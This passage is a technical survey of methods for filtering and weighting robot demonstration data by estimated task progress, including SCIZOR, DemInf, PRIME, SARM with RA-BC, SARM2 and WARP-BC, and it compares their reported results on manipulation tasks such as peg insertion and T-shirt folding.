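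In the robomimic ablation, removing only duplicates gave a success rate of 48.3%, compared with about 56.9% for training on all the data, so deduplication alone can't explain SCIZOR's gain on that benchmark. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried deleting the same amount of data at random, which did worse than SCIZOR, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain either.

The best share to delete was 30% on one dataset and 10% on another. Someone with a new dataset can't determine the right share from the scores and would have to train and test several policies to find it.

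Zhang, Xie and colleagues also sorted removed segments by hand. The *SCIZOR* project page (2026) shows a dropped bowl, a slow approach and a long pause among them. Some of the removed segments had nothing wrong with them. Filtering still improved results overall, but an average success rate can't show whether removing these good segments made the policy lose a rarely needed skill.

### DemInf and filtering whole recordings

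On robomimic, SCIZOR did not beat DemInf, a method that keeps or discards entire recordings. On Sirius-Fleet it beat DemInf by 19.2%.

DemInf doesn't measure progress at all. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score a recording by its contribution to the mutual information between states S and actions A,

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

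H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large if the dataset contains many different actions. The second term is small if the situation largely determines the action, which makes the data easier to imitate. To estimate the quantity, DemInf compresses observations and action chunks into short vectors and counts how many neighbours each one has. It then averages the estimates over each recording and discards the recordings with the lowest averages.

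Hejna and colleagues scored every step but chose not to filter individual steps by score. Exactly when a gripper closes is hard to predict, even in a good demonstration. In the better operators' recordings of the nut-placing task, the score was lowest between about steps 50 and 75, during the grasp. Deleting low-scoring steps would therefore have removed the grasp while keeping the easy reach.

DemInf can rate a recording with a long pause too highly, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Hejna and colleagues therefore recommend removing pauses beforehand. SCIZOR can detect these pauses, while DemInf can detect when an operator works at a normal speed but handles the same situation differently each time.

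That may explain the split between the two benchmarks. The robomimic data comes from operators with different levels of skill, so much of the difference in quality is between recordings. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reran DemInf on robomimic's can-moving task, where removing half the recordings raised success from 91% to 100%. In Sirius-Fleet, a single recording can contain both a stuck policy and a person rescuing it, and a trajectory-level filter must keep or discard both.

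Discarding whole recordings also removes useful training data. Hejna and colleagues collected 60 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen in a cup and had the operator make deliberate mistakes in half of them. A policy trained on all 60 did slightly better than one trained on the half that DemInf scored highest, though each policy was tested in only 15 trials.

Finer filtering isn't always better, however. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested a method that chooses a separate quality measure for each phase of a task. Across three contact-rich tasks with five training runs per condition, it was never the best of the three strategies and was the worst on two tasks. In a later T-shirt-folding test in *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), the policy trained on data selected by SCIZOR succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, while the one trained on data selected by DemInf succeeded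 in 18. However, SCIZOR had kept about twice as much data, and the two were nearly equal in simulation when they kept the same amount.

### If most of the data is bad

SCIZOR relies on most of the data being good, because it learns the usual pace from the same recordings it filters. If most operators hesitate before a grasp, the hesitation becomes part of the usual pace.

The bins from the earlier example show how quickly this can matter. Suppose that training pairs are spread evenly over the five bins, that frames of a moving robot look alike only at the shortest gap, and that frames from a long pause look alike at every gap. If a share p of the frames lies in long pauses, the mean gap between two frames that look alike is

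(0.25 + 11.25p) / (1 + 4p) seconds.

When p is 5%, the predicted time is 0.68 seconds, so a two-second pause scores 1.32. When p is 50%, the predicted time is 1.96 seconds, so the same pause scores only 0.04 and looks like normal progress. This difference arises because SCIZOR takes the mean of the bins. If it used the most likely bin instead, the pause would score 1.75 in both cases.

### Waiting, stirring and slow movements

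The other assumption is that progress is linear in time, so one second of an ordinary recording counts as one second of progress, whatever happens during it. This is still a common starting point. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains its estimator on the label t/T and assumes successful demonstrations are close to optimal.

This approach handles waiting and repeated motions badly. A robot holding an opaque cup under a dispenser sees nearly the same image throughout, and a robot stirring sees the same images on every turn. In both cases, the same pair of images can be separated by many different lengths of time, so the predicted gap depends on the mix of gaps in the model's training pairs and hardly at all on whether the waiting or stirring was useful. If the predicted gap is short, the filter treats the segment as a stall.

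The damage can be severe because the recordings also contain the moment when the operator stops stirring. Suppose operators keep stirring in 95% of chunks and lift the spoon in 5%. If the filter deletes all the stirring and keeps the lifting, lifting the spoon is the only recorded action left for that situation, so the policy stops stirring at once.

A slow, careful movement is less likely to be removed if the camera can resolve it and most operators move at a similar pace. A movement of only a millimetre or two may look like a pause, and if some operators hurry, the careful ones look inefficient by comparison. A dataset of only successes leaves out the hurried attempts that knocked something over, so the time remaining in the task doesn't reflect the risk of hurrying.

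The image alone may not show that a movement has to be slow. *VOLT* (2026) describes a robot that should move quickly to pick up a tower of blocks and slowly while carrying it. Two methods for speeding up demonstrations got this wrong. SAIL accelerated the whole transfer, and DemoSpeedup alternated between accelerating and keeping the original speed.

*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that slow parts of a demonstration need to stay slow. It keeps more of the original timing where a policy's predicted actions agree closely, on the theory that these moments require precision. In tests on 11 simulated tasks, running every action at double speed cut one type of policy's average success from 77% to 69%, while training on selectively accelerated demonstrations raised it to 82%. The comparison isn't clean, because the uniform speed-up was applied only at run time,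 to a policy that had not been trained at that speed.

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested deletion more directly. On nine simulated two-armed tasks, 84.9% of their policy's failed trials contained idling, in which the robot got stuck making tiny movements. They removed small actions from the demonstrations and had the policy carry out 40 steps between observations instead of 20. Only 3.5% of failures then contained idling, but overall success often fell, even after extensive tuning. They think this is because small actions tend to occur where the task requires precision. The longer interval between observations may also have contributed, and their filter measured the size of a movement, not its progress.

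### PRIME: measuring distance through other demonstrations

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRIME, which measures progress by distance instead of time. PRIME estimates how far the robot would still have to move if it could follow the best parts of all the recordings.

PRIME builds a graph in which each recorded time step is a point, or node. It connects consecutive steps of the same recording. It also connects steps from different recordings if the robot's hand and fingers are in nearly the same position and the camera images look alike to DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Each connection has a length:

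length = distance moved by the hand + α × change in the fingers' position,

with α = 0.1. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the remaining distance d from every step to a successful end state. The progress gain over an action chunk of H steps is

g = d(at time t) − d(at time t+H).

An invented example shows why several recordings help. An operator brings a peg to the mouth of a hole, drifts 3 cm to the side, comes back and pushes the peg in by 2 cm. Judged by this recording alone, the remaining path is 8 cm at the first arrival, 5 cm at the far end of the drift and 2 cm after the return, so the drift looks like 3 cm of progress. If a second recording shows the operator inserting the peg immediately, PRIME connects the first arrival to it, and the remaining distance at that point becomes 2 cm. The drift then raises the distance to 5 cm, a gain of −3 cm, and the return brings it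 back to 2 cm, a gain of +3 cm.

The connections between recordings have to be physically possible. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested this by moving the real robot between connected positions, using 20 new recordings that averaged more than 200 new connections each. More than 99.4% of the connections worked. The failures involved a held object that had rotated by less than 3°, too little for the image comparison to detect.

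Such a false connection could distort the gain for corrections. When a slightly crooked peg can't enter the hole, the operator has to lift it and try again. If the graph contains only that route, lifting the peg brings the robot closer to success and gets a positive gain. But if PRIME connects the crooked peg's state to that of a straight peg, the graph has a path directly into the hole, and lifting appears to move the robot away from success.

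PRIME also doesn't solve the problem of waiting. A robot that has to stand still makes no progress by this measure, and the two halves of a stirring motion can cancel out. Slow movements fare better because they are credited with whatever distance they cover.

For offline training, PRIME doesn't delete anything, though its paper calls the procedure step-level filtering. It draws chunks for training with probability proportional to

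exp( min(g, 0.1) / 0.05 ).

A chunk with a gain of 0.1 or more therefore appears about 7.4 times as often as one with no gain. If the distances are in metres, a 10 cm reach gets this full factor, while a 5 mm alignment gets a factor of only 1.1. Because the formula has no baseline, it favours phases with large movements. Within the alignment phase, a 5 mm advance appears only 1.2 times as often as a 5 mm retreat.

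### Peg insertion and three other tasks

In their main result, from a peg-insertion task, Wang, Tang and colleagues report 50% success from cloning all the data, 66.7% after removing low-quality recordings, and 100% with step-level filtering. With 30 trials per policy, that is 15, 20 and 30 successes. The first improvement is only about 1.3 times its standard error, but the second is far too large to be due to chance.

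The last two figures match the detailed results for training on "expert" demonstrations of the harder version of the task. These demonstrations are good overall but contain small errors. The 50% figure matches none of the detailed cloning results. With "noisy" demonstrations of the same task, which include repeated insertion attempts and other flaws, cloning succeeded only 20% of the time.

The table gives success rates for all four tasks, again with 30 trials per policy. The team collected 20 demonstrations for the drawer, 30 for the standard peg and 50 each for the harder peg and the charger. "Time-based" means the same sampling rule used scores from an estimator trained on linear progress.

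| Task | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Time-based | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, place object | noisy | 86.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| | expert | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Insert peg | noisy | 33.3% | 16.7% | 73.3% |
| | expert | 86.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Insert peg, harder | noisy | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| | expert | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Insert charger | noisy | 10.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
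| | expert | 46.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% |

PRIME on noisy data did about as well as plain cloning on expert data for the harder peg task and the charger task, and somewhat worse for the other two. The 100% result came from both choosing good recordings and scoring their steps, so it doesn't show that scoring can replace choosing.

The time-based estimator made the policy worse in all eight comparisons. Exact t/T labels would have given every chunk of a recording the same gain, so the harm must come from the estimator's deviations from those labels or from differences in recording length. Either way, these results are the clearest evidence here against assuming that progress is linear in precise tasks.

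Learned estimators with less rigid assumptions also did poorly. Wang, Tang and colleagues retrained several published designs on their data and used the same sampling rule for each. On the expert charger demonstrations, all seven alternatives to PRIME, including the time-based one, did worse than plain cloning, averaging 27% against 46.7%. All seven are compared with the same cloning result, so a lucky cloning run would make them all look worse. But if the drop is real, the estimators' errors harmed the policy even though the demonstrations were good.

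When the team replaced the graph with a much simpler score, the straight-line distance to the goal, the policy for the harder peg succeeded in 56.7% of trials on noisy data, more than with any of the learned estimators. On the drawer task, the same score cut success to 33.3%, far below plain cloning, probably because the robot has to move away from the goal for part of that task.

PRIME's results also depend on how close two robot positions must be before it connects them. On the harder peg task, success ranged from 30% to 70% depending on this limit. PRIME made too few connections when the limit was strict and created impossible shortcuts when it was loose. The team compared the settings by training a policy with each and running it on the robot.

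## SARM: weighting a T-shirt-folding dataset by predicted gain

The time-based estimator that did badly in PRIME's tests learned from labels that rise evenly from 0 to 1 over each recording. These labels get worse as the recordings vary more in length. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in T-shirt folding, where some crumpled shirts fall open almost at once and others take many attempts to flatten, so the label for a fully flattened shirt can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

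*SARM* came out in September 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It introduces Stage-Aware Reward Modeling (SARM), an estimator built around the stages of the task, and uses the estimator's scores to weight 200 hours of demonstrations. To test how much the estimator matters, it also compares a policy trained on the same data with the same weighting rule but another estimator's scores.

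### Labels based on stages

Suppose two operators both take 40 seconds to fold a flat shirt and put it away. The first flattens the shirt in 10 seconds, so the flat shirt appears at 10/50 = 0.2 of the recording. The second takes 160 seconds to flatten it, so the flat shirt appears at 160/200 = 0.8. An estimator trained on both recordings gets labels of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same flat shirt, and its best prediction is the average, 0.5.

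The labels also distort the gains during folding, which both operators did equally well. Each second of folding raises the label by 0.02 in the short recording and by 0.005 in the long one. The second operator's folding looks a quarter as productive because the flattening before it was slow.

To get more consistent labels, annotators watched each video and marked where each subtask began and ended. Chen and colleagues then computed the average share of the recording that each subtask took. If α is that share for the current subtask, P is the total share of all earlier subtasks, and τ is the fraction of the current subtask that has passed, the label is

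y = P + α·τ.

In a set of 500 annotated recordings, the shares were 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the center, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it in the corner. A flat shirt that is ready to fold therefore has the label 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35 in every recording, however long the flattening took.

Because the shares come from average durations, progress rises at about the same average rate in every subtask. This avoids much of the plug-and-socket problem, in which a whole phase gets low gains just because it is slow. But within a subtask, the label still rises at a constant rate, even during a pause.

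The estimator consists of two small networks on top of CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and text into vectors. They receive the first frame of the recording, eight recent frames spaced one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. One network predicts the subtask, and the other uses that prediction to estimate τ.

Chen and colleagues annotated only recordings in which the operator made no mistakes. To show the estimator what lost progress looks like, they added a few earlier frames in reverse order to the end of some training sequences and labeled them with falling progress. For example, a video of a robot grasping a cup, played backward from the moment of the grasp, looks like the robot dropping the cup. The technique comes from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

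### Reward-aligned behavior cloning

Chen and colleagues call their training rule reward-aligned behavior cloning (RA-BC). It starts with the progress gain g over one action chunk. During training, the program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the gains it has processed. If the mean is negative, it uses 0 instead. From these it computes the same bounded weight that Qin and colleagues use, here called ramp(g), which rises in a straight line from 0 at μ − 2σ to 1 at μ + 2σ. RA-BC adds a fixed rule at each end, with a threshold κ for clearly good chunks:

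- w = 1 if g is above κ
- w = ramp(g) if g is between 0 and κ
- w = 0 if g is negative.

If ℓ is the ordinary cloning loss of a chunk, the training loss is

L = Σ w·ℓ / Σ w,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. ARM, a later estimator that predicts the gain directly, uses RA-BC too.

For example, let μ = 0.02, σ = 0.01 and κ = 0.03, so the ramp runs from 0 to 0.04. The last column gives each chunk's share of the total weight in a batch of these four.

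| Gain | Which part of the rule applies | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | negative gain | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | ramp | 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.02 | ramp | 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.04 | above κ | 1 | 57% |

The fixed rules make the weight jump at certain gains. A gain of exactly 0.03 gets a weight of 0.75, and anything slightly larger gets 1. The weight can also jump at zero. If σ were 0.02 instead of 0.01, a chunk with a gain of exactly zero would get 0.25, and one just below zero would get 0. The estimated gains during a pause scatter around zero, so roughly half of its chunks would keep about a quarter of the full weight, and which half would depend on small errors in the estimates.

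In the experiment, κ was 0.01 and a chunk was 25 actions at 30 per second, or 0.83 seconds. A chunk therefore got full weight if, at the chunk's estimated pace, the whole task would take less than 83 seconds. Chen and colleagues round this to a minute and a half and say that only the fastest 5% of demonstrations were that quick. In a two-minute recording, the average gain per chunk is about 0.007, which is below κ.

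These gains are much smaller than the estimator's errors. On demonstrations held out from training, SARM had a mean squared error of 0.009, or a typical error of about 0.095, which is more than nine times κ. The weights can be useful only if the errors at two moments less than a second apart are nearly equal, so that they cancel in the subtraction.

Even a little independent noise would do a lot of damage. If each estimate also had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, a chunk with a true gain of 0.007 would get a negative score, and hence no weight, 31% of the time. A completely stalled chunk would score above κ, and get full weight, 24% of the time. Consistent bias in the estimates is much less of a problem for RA-BC than random noise.

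### Four T-shirt-folding policies

Chen and colleagues collected the 200 hours of demonstrations on a pair of YAM arms and made a 20-hour subset of recordings shorter than two minutes. They fine-tuned π0 in four ways: plain cloning on all the data, plain cloning on the short subset, RA-BC on all the data with SARM's scores, and RA-BC on all the data with scores from ReWiND's estimator.

The SARM paper tested each policy on three tasks, with four trials for each of three shirts (red, blue and black), or 12 trials per task. The easiest task was to take a shirt out of a box and place it on the table, and every policy succeeded in all 12 trials. The harder tasks were to fold a flat shirt within three minutes, and to take a crumpled shirt from the box, flatten it, fold it and put it in the corner within five minutes.

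| Training | Flat, 20,000 steps | Flat, 40,000 steps | Crumpled, 20,000 steps | Crumpled, 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all data | 0/12 | 1/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
| Plain cloning, short subset | 4/12 | 7/12 | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| ReWiND weights, all data | 1/12 | 6/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 |
| SARM weights, all data | 7/12 | 10/12 | 6/12 | 8/12 |

After 40,000 training steps, the policy trained with SARM weights succeeded in 18 of 24 trials on the two harder tasks, while plain behavior cloning on the same data succeeded in 1 of 24. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

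The comparison with the short subset is more informative, because choosing recordings by duration requires no learned progress estimates. Weighting's lead of 10 successes to 7 on flat shirts could easily be luck, but its lead of 8 to 0 on crumpled shirts is unlikely to be. The quickest recordings probably show mostly shirts that were easy to flatten, so the policy trained on them rarely saw what to do with a difficult one. Weighting individual chunks keeps the productive parts of long recordings, including successful attempts at flattening a difficult shirt.

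Plain cloning might have done better with more training. If the reported batch size of 32 is the total, 40,000 steps cover about 1.3 million training examples, while the full dataset has 21.6 million frames. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes a similar project in which π0 trained on 131 hours of folding demonstrations for 200,000 steps with batches of 256, or about 51 million examples. With plain cloning, it folded 8 of 10 flat shirts but none of the 10 crumpled ones. The robots and demonstrations differed, but the result suggests that plain cloning's 1/12 on flat shirts partly reflects a short training run.

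Chen and colleagues trained all four policies for the same number of steps, so the comparison is still fair for that budget, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after longer training. In a later test by Yu and colleagues, success with SARM's weights fell from 19/20 to 2/20 once the training data included longer demonstrations.

### The same rule with ReWiND's scores

Success at 40,000 steps fell from 10/12 to 6/12 on flat shirts and from 8/12 to 3/12 on crumpled ones when ReWiND's estimator replaced SARM's. The demonstrations, starting model and weighting rule were the same.

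Twelve trials leave a lot of uncertainty about each policy's success rate. The 95% confidence interval for a result of 8/12 runs from 35% to 90%. If the two policies were equally good at folding flat shirts, a gap of 10 to 6 or wider, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five. For crumpled shirts, a gap of 8 to 3 or wider would occur about one time in ten. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 83% and 50% takes more than 30 trials per policy.

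Both gaps favor SARM, however, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. A combined difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in 50. That assumes the trials were independent, which they probably weren't. After 20,000 steps, for example, the SARM-weighted policy succeeded in all four trials with the crumpled blue shirt and in none with the black one. Chen and colleagues also trained only one policy per estimator, so some of the difference could come from random variation between training runs.

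ReWiND's weights still helped. The policy trained with them succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, compared with 1 for plain cloning on the same data, a gap that would be very unlikely if the weights had no effect. In PRIME's charger experiment, however, every alternative estimator did worse than plain cloning. The data may explain the difference. Most of the 200 hours of folding was slow, so even rough scores could remove a lot of wasted time, whereas the charger demonstrations where the estimators did worse were mostly good and had less to remove.

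Zhang and colleagues originally trained ReWiND's estimator on labels of the form t/T to help a robot learn new tasks by practicing them. During practice, a person judges each trial, and the robot gets a bonus if it succeeded. That bonus can partly make up for errors in the estimated progress. RA-BC has no such human check during training, and its weights depend entirely on the estimator.

### Checking the estimators on real rollouts

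To see where the estimators went wrong, Chen and colleagues ran policies from different stages of training on the robot. They collected 12 successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed rollouts, then used each estimator to classify them. A rollout counted as a predicted success if its estimated progress was above 0.8 at the end and averaged above 0.6 over the last third. They divided the rest into partial successes and failures by average estimated progress.

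| Estimator | Successes recognized | Partial successes recognized | Failures recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12/12 | 11/12 | 12/12 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12/12 | 9/12 | 9/12 |
| ReWiND | 12/12 | 8/12 | 7/12 |
| GVL | 0/12 | 6/12 | 5/12 |

ReWiND and SARM classified successful rollouts equally well. Of the other 24 rollouts, ReWiND classified 15 correctly and SARM 23. Randomly labeling each one a partial success or a failure would get 12 right on average, so ReWiND was only slightly better than guessing.

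In one failed rollout, the robot flattened the shirt and nearly finished folding it, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND still gave the final state a high score, perhaps because a shirt in the corner usually means the task is done. SARM's estimate fell when the robot crumpled the shirt.

This test checks the training weights only indirectly. It uses robot rollouts and mostly measures whether the overall level of estimated progress is right, while the weights come from human demonstrations and depend on changes in progress over less than a second. But the long demonstrations probably contain some of the same fumbles and retries as the rollouts, so an estimator that misjudges them in rollouts is likely to misjudge them in demonstrations too.

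The example demonstrations that Chen and colleagues plot provide more direct evidence. In them, ReWiND's estimates oscillate and sometimes drop suddenly even when the operator is doing well. RA-BC would give zero weight to the good actions during such a drop and full weight to whatever the operator was doing when the estimate recovered. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these jumps or the misjudged failures harmed the policy more.

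Comparing estimators only on demonstrations can also lead to choosing the worse one. SARM trained without reversed frames had a slightly lower error on held-out demonstrations, 0.008 instead of 0.009, but it recognized three fewer failures and two fewer partial successes. Training loss is also an unreliable guide to policy performance. Both policies trained with RA-BC ended with a lower loss than both plain ones, yet on flat shirts the ReWiND-weighted policy did no better than plain cloning on the short subset.

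So the most useful check in this project came from running policies on the robot, which offline training doesn't require.

SARM's lead over ReWiND was much smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, a shorter task that involves no cloth. SARM sorted 30 of 36 rollouts correctly and ReWiND 28. Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy with either estimator's weights on that task. SARM also needed a fair amount of annotation. A version trained only on a separate set of 200 recordings divided into finer subtasks recognized just 5 of 12 failed T-shirt rollouts.

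### Using SARM without stage labels

Hugging Face added SARM and RA-BC to LeRobot, the open-source robotics library it maintains, and used both in its own folding project. To avoid annotation, it ran SARM in a mode that treats the whole task as one stage. In this mode, the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 over each recording, so they have the problem that SARM's stages were meant to solve.

On the full dataset of 5,688 recordings, Hugging Face found no statistically detectable benefit from RA-BC. A π0.5 policy, the successor to π0, succeeded in 7 of 20 trials when trained without RA-BC and 8 of 20 when trained with it. Both versions predicted movements relative to the robot's current position. Neither version folded a crumpled shirt in any trial.

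The large improvement came with better data. Hugging Face combined the best existing demonstrations with new ones in which all operators folded the same way, for a total of 1,200 recordings. After further training on these with RA-BC, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, including 8 of 10 with crumpled shirts.

RA-BC may have contributed to this. Two other policies started from the same π0.5 checkpoint and trained on the same curated recordings. The one trained with plain cloning succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, and the one trained with RA-BC succeeded in 15 of 20. But Hugging Face lists relative actions as another difference between the two runs, so the weights may not explain the whole improvement.

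The choice of κ could also have limited the effect. Hugging Face's *SARM* guide warns that if κ is too low, most chunks get full weight and RA-BC becomes plain behavior cloning. It recommends checking during training that the average weight stays between about 0.3 and 0.8. Hugging Face's recordings lasted 83 seconds on average and its chunks were one second long, so the average gain was about 0.012. With the default κ of 0.01, an average chunk would get full weight. Hugging Face also tried a κ of 0.0215, in the run that succeeded 8 times out of 20.

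The guide adds that RA-BC helps little if all the demonstrations are already good. Hugging Face's results don't fully match this, since RA-BC gave the clearest improvement on the curated data. One possible explanation is that the curated recordings used a single folding method, which made it easier for the estimator to tell fast from slow progress. The project didn't test this.

### SARM2: scoring the policy's own attempts

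*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng et al., June 2026) extended the method to many tasks and to data that the robot collects itself. It recognizes 21 general actions, such as picking up, folding, wiping and inserting, instead of stages specific to T-shirts. The predicted action helps a second network estimate progress. The progress labels are −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1, so they are again based on elapsed time, as in ReWiND.

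The team used SARM2 in a training loop called SPIRAL:

1. Fine-tune π0.5 on demonstrations with plain cloning, and let it make about 100 attempts at the task.
2. Have people divide these attempts into segments and label each as fast progress, slow progress, an adjustment or a mistake. Fine-tune SARM2 on the labels.
3. Meanwhile, improve the policy with offline reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, using scores from the original SARM2.
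4. Let the improved policy make about 100 new attempts, score them with the fine-tuned SARM2, and train on those scores. Repeat this step with each new policy.

Unlike RA-BC, SPIRAL uses the scores as rewards to train a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The critic also learns from whether each whole attempt succeeded. A small additional network then learns to correct π0.5's actions so that the critic predicts high reward, with a penalty for large corrections. The robot can therefore learn actions that never occurred in the demonstrations, which weighted cloning can't teach it.

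Chen and colleagues tested the loop on folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. The methods in the last three rows of the table start from the same offline policy but get their rewards from different sources. They fine-tuned Robometer on the same labeled attempts as SARM2.

| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| RA-BC with SARM2 scores | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
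| Offline reinforcement learning with SARM2 scores | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Three rounds, rewarding only final success | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Three rounds, Robometer scores | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Three rounds, SARM2 scores | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

When trained on demonstrations alone, RA-BC and the more complicated reinforcement learning each succeeded in 21 of 44 trials. Practice helped a lot only when the estimator was good enough. After three rounds, the number of successes was 38 with SARM2's scores, 28 with Robometer's, and 20 when only final success earned a reward.

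SARM2 scores the new attempts itself, so only the people who label the first 100 can correct it. Labeling takes them two to three hours per task. The team takes those 100 attempts from the weakest policy because it fails in the most varied ways.

In the whiteboard task, the first policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand. None of the demonstrators had done this, so checking SARM2 on the demonstrations could not have shown how it would score that grip. The board wobbled with every stroke but still got cleaner, so the policy was making progress in the ordinary sense. People labeled these segments as adjustments, which earned no reward, and after the training loop the policy no longer used that grip.

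Crumpled shorts remained difficult, and the policy still failed in 4 of 12 trials after three rounds. Chen and colleagues report that SARM2 often couldn't distinguish attempts that made the cloth flatter from those that didn't, especially among the first few attempts. In those cases, its scores stayed level or became noisy.

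## WARP-BC: a test on datasets of falling quality

Yu and colleagues published WARP-RM in June 2026. It needs none of SARM's annotations because it learns from demonstrations played back at altered speeds. It estimates how fast the task is progressing and in which direction, not how much of it is done. WARP-BC is behavior cloning weighted by these speeds. Yu and colleagues tested it on three T-shirt-folding datasets, each with slower demonstrations than the last, and then compared it with SARM, SCIZOR and DemInf on the same robot. Five of SARM's six authors also worked on WARP-RM, so they knew the method they were retesting.

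### Labels from altered playback

A training example consists of 32 frames from a successful demonstration. At normal speed, neighboring frames would be 1.5 seconds apart and the whole window would last 46.5 seconds. A sampling program varies these gaps, and wider gaps make the operator look faster. The playback switches direction about once per window on average. The program also reverses half of the windows from end to end.

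The label for frame j is its signed displacement from the start of the window,

y_j = (i_j − i_0) / 1395,

where i_j is the frame's position in the recording and 1,395 is the number of video frames in 46.5 seconds. WARP-RM sees only the images, so to predict the labels it has to learn how much a shirt normally changes in a given time.

To score a demonstration, WARP-RM looks at 32 frames spaced exactly 1.5 seconds apart. The progress speed between two neighboring frames is

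v_j = 31·(y_j − y_{j−1}),

because the window has 31 gaps. If the shirt changes as much as it normally would in 1.5 seconds, the speed is 1. If the operator waits, it is close to 0. If a half-folded shirt falls open, the frames resemble folding in reverse and the speed is negative. The window slides along the recording one video frame at a time, and the program averages all the speeds predicted for the same moment, up to 1,395 of them.

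Averaging removes much of the random error that can spoil SARM's gains, but not the errors that all the windows share. It also blurs the result. Each predicted speed covers 1.5 seconds, so the average for one moment reflects what happened up to 1.5 seconds before and after it.

Yu and colleagues trained WARP-RM on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, all under a minute, so a speed of 1 is the pace of a quick operator. This avoids SCIZOR's trouble with common hesitations. But short demonstrations contain few mistakes, so WARP-RM learns about setbacks mostly from reversed video. Yu and colleagues warn that reversed video can show physically implausible events and that real setbacks may look different. They advise checking whether the scores are useful on each new task.

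### The speed at the end of a chunk

An action chunk lasts one second, and its weight depends on the speed at its last frame:

w = v_end if v_end > τ, and 0 otherwise.

With the threshold τ at 1, WARP-BC deletes every chunk that doesn't end faster than the quick reference demonstrations. It does this before training, so the deleted chunks take up no space in the training batches. Among the remaining chunks, one that ends at speed 2.4 counts twice as much as one that ends at 1.2.

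Suppose that in a one-second chunk, an operator pulls a sleeve across the shirt at speed 2 for 0.7 seconds, then loses it, and the speed is −0.5 for the remaining 0.3 seconds. The average speed is 1.25, so a rule based on the average would keep the chunk. WARP-BC deletes the chunk because its last frame has a speed of −0.5. Conversely, WARP-BC can keep a chunk that starts with a fumble and ends in rapid progress.

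On the middle dataset, the last-frame rule led to 19 successes in 20 trials. Averaging over the chunk led to 15, and averaging over the one second after the chunk led to 14. Either difference could be due to chance, but successful folds per hour also fell, from 27.4 to 17.4 and 15.9 respectively.

### Longer demonstrations, worse policies

The three training sets come from one large collection of successful demonstrations. They contain recordings of up to 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and each larger set includes everything in the smaller ones. Length is a rough stand-in for quality, because longer recordings tend to contain more hesitation and retries.

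Yu and colleagues trained π0 on each set, with and without the weights. In each trial, the robot had 240 seconds to take a crumpled shirt from a bin, flatten it, fold it and move it to the corner of the table. When calculating folds per hour, they counted a failed trial as taking the full 240 seconds.

| Training set | Method | Success | Mean time when successful | Folds per hour | Chunks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
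| Up to 60 s (36 hours) | Plain cloning | 20/20 | 113.8 s | 31.6 | 100% |
| | WARP-BC | 20/20 | 63.9 s | 56.3 | 35.7% |
| Up to 90 s (71 hours) | Plain cloning | 2/20 | 199.0 s | 1.5 | 100% |
| | WARP-BC | 19/20 | 118.8 s | 27.4 | 34.4% |
| Up to 120 s (140 hours) | Plain cloning | 0/20 | none | 0 | 100% |
| | WARP-BC | 14/20 | 117.4 s | 16.3 | 22.5% |

Every demonstration in the middle set ends with a folded shirt, but adding the slower ones cut plain cloning's successes from 20 to 2. The resulting policies often repeated small adjustments until time ran out. WARP-BC prevented most of this and completed 18 times as many folds per hour, a difference far too large to be due to chance in the trials.

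Still, a stopwatch would have done about as well on the middle set. Plain cloning on the 60-second set produced 31.6 folds an hour, slightly more than WARP-BC's 27.4 on the 90-second set. Someone who had simply discarded all recordings longer than a minute would have lost nothing by not having a progress estimator. WARP-BC was most useful on top of that choice, where it raised the rate from 31.6 to 56.3. (In the SARM experiment, choosing short recordings failed on crumpled shirts, so a length limit isn't always a good substitute.)

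The larger sets also show that the threshold lets harmful data through. Multiplying each set's hours by the share kept gives about 12.9 hours of retained chunks in the first set, 24.5 in the second and 31.4 in the third. If the threshold was 1 throughout, the second set's retained data includes all of the first set's, plus 11.6 hours of other chunks that scored above 1. With this data added, mean completion time rose from 64 to 119 seconds.

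So the extra chunks can't have been as good as their scores suggested, at least in combination with the others. WARP-RM may have overrated some of them. Others may really have been fast but used a different way of folding, and a policy can't easily mix the two. The speeds don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither problem was visible until the policies ran on the robot.

### The retest of SARM, SCIZOR and DemInf

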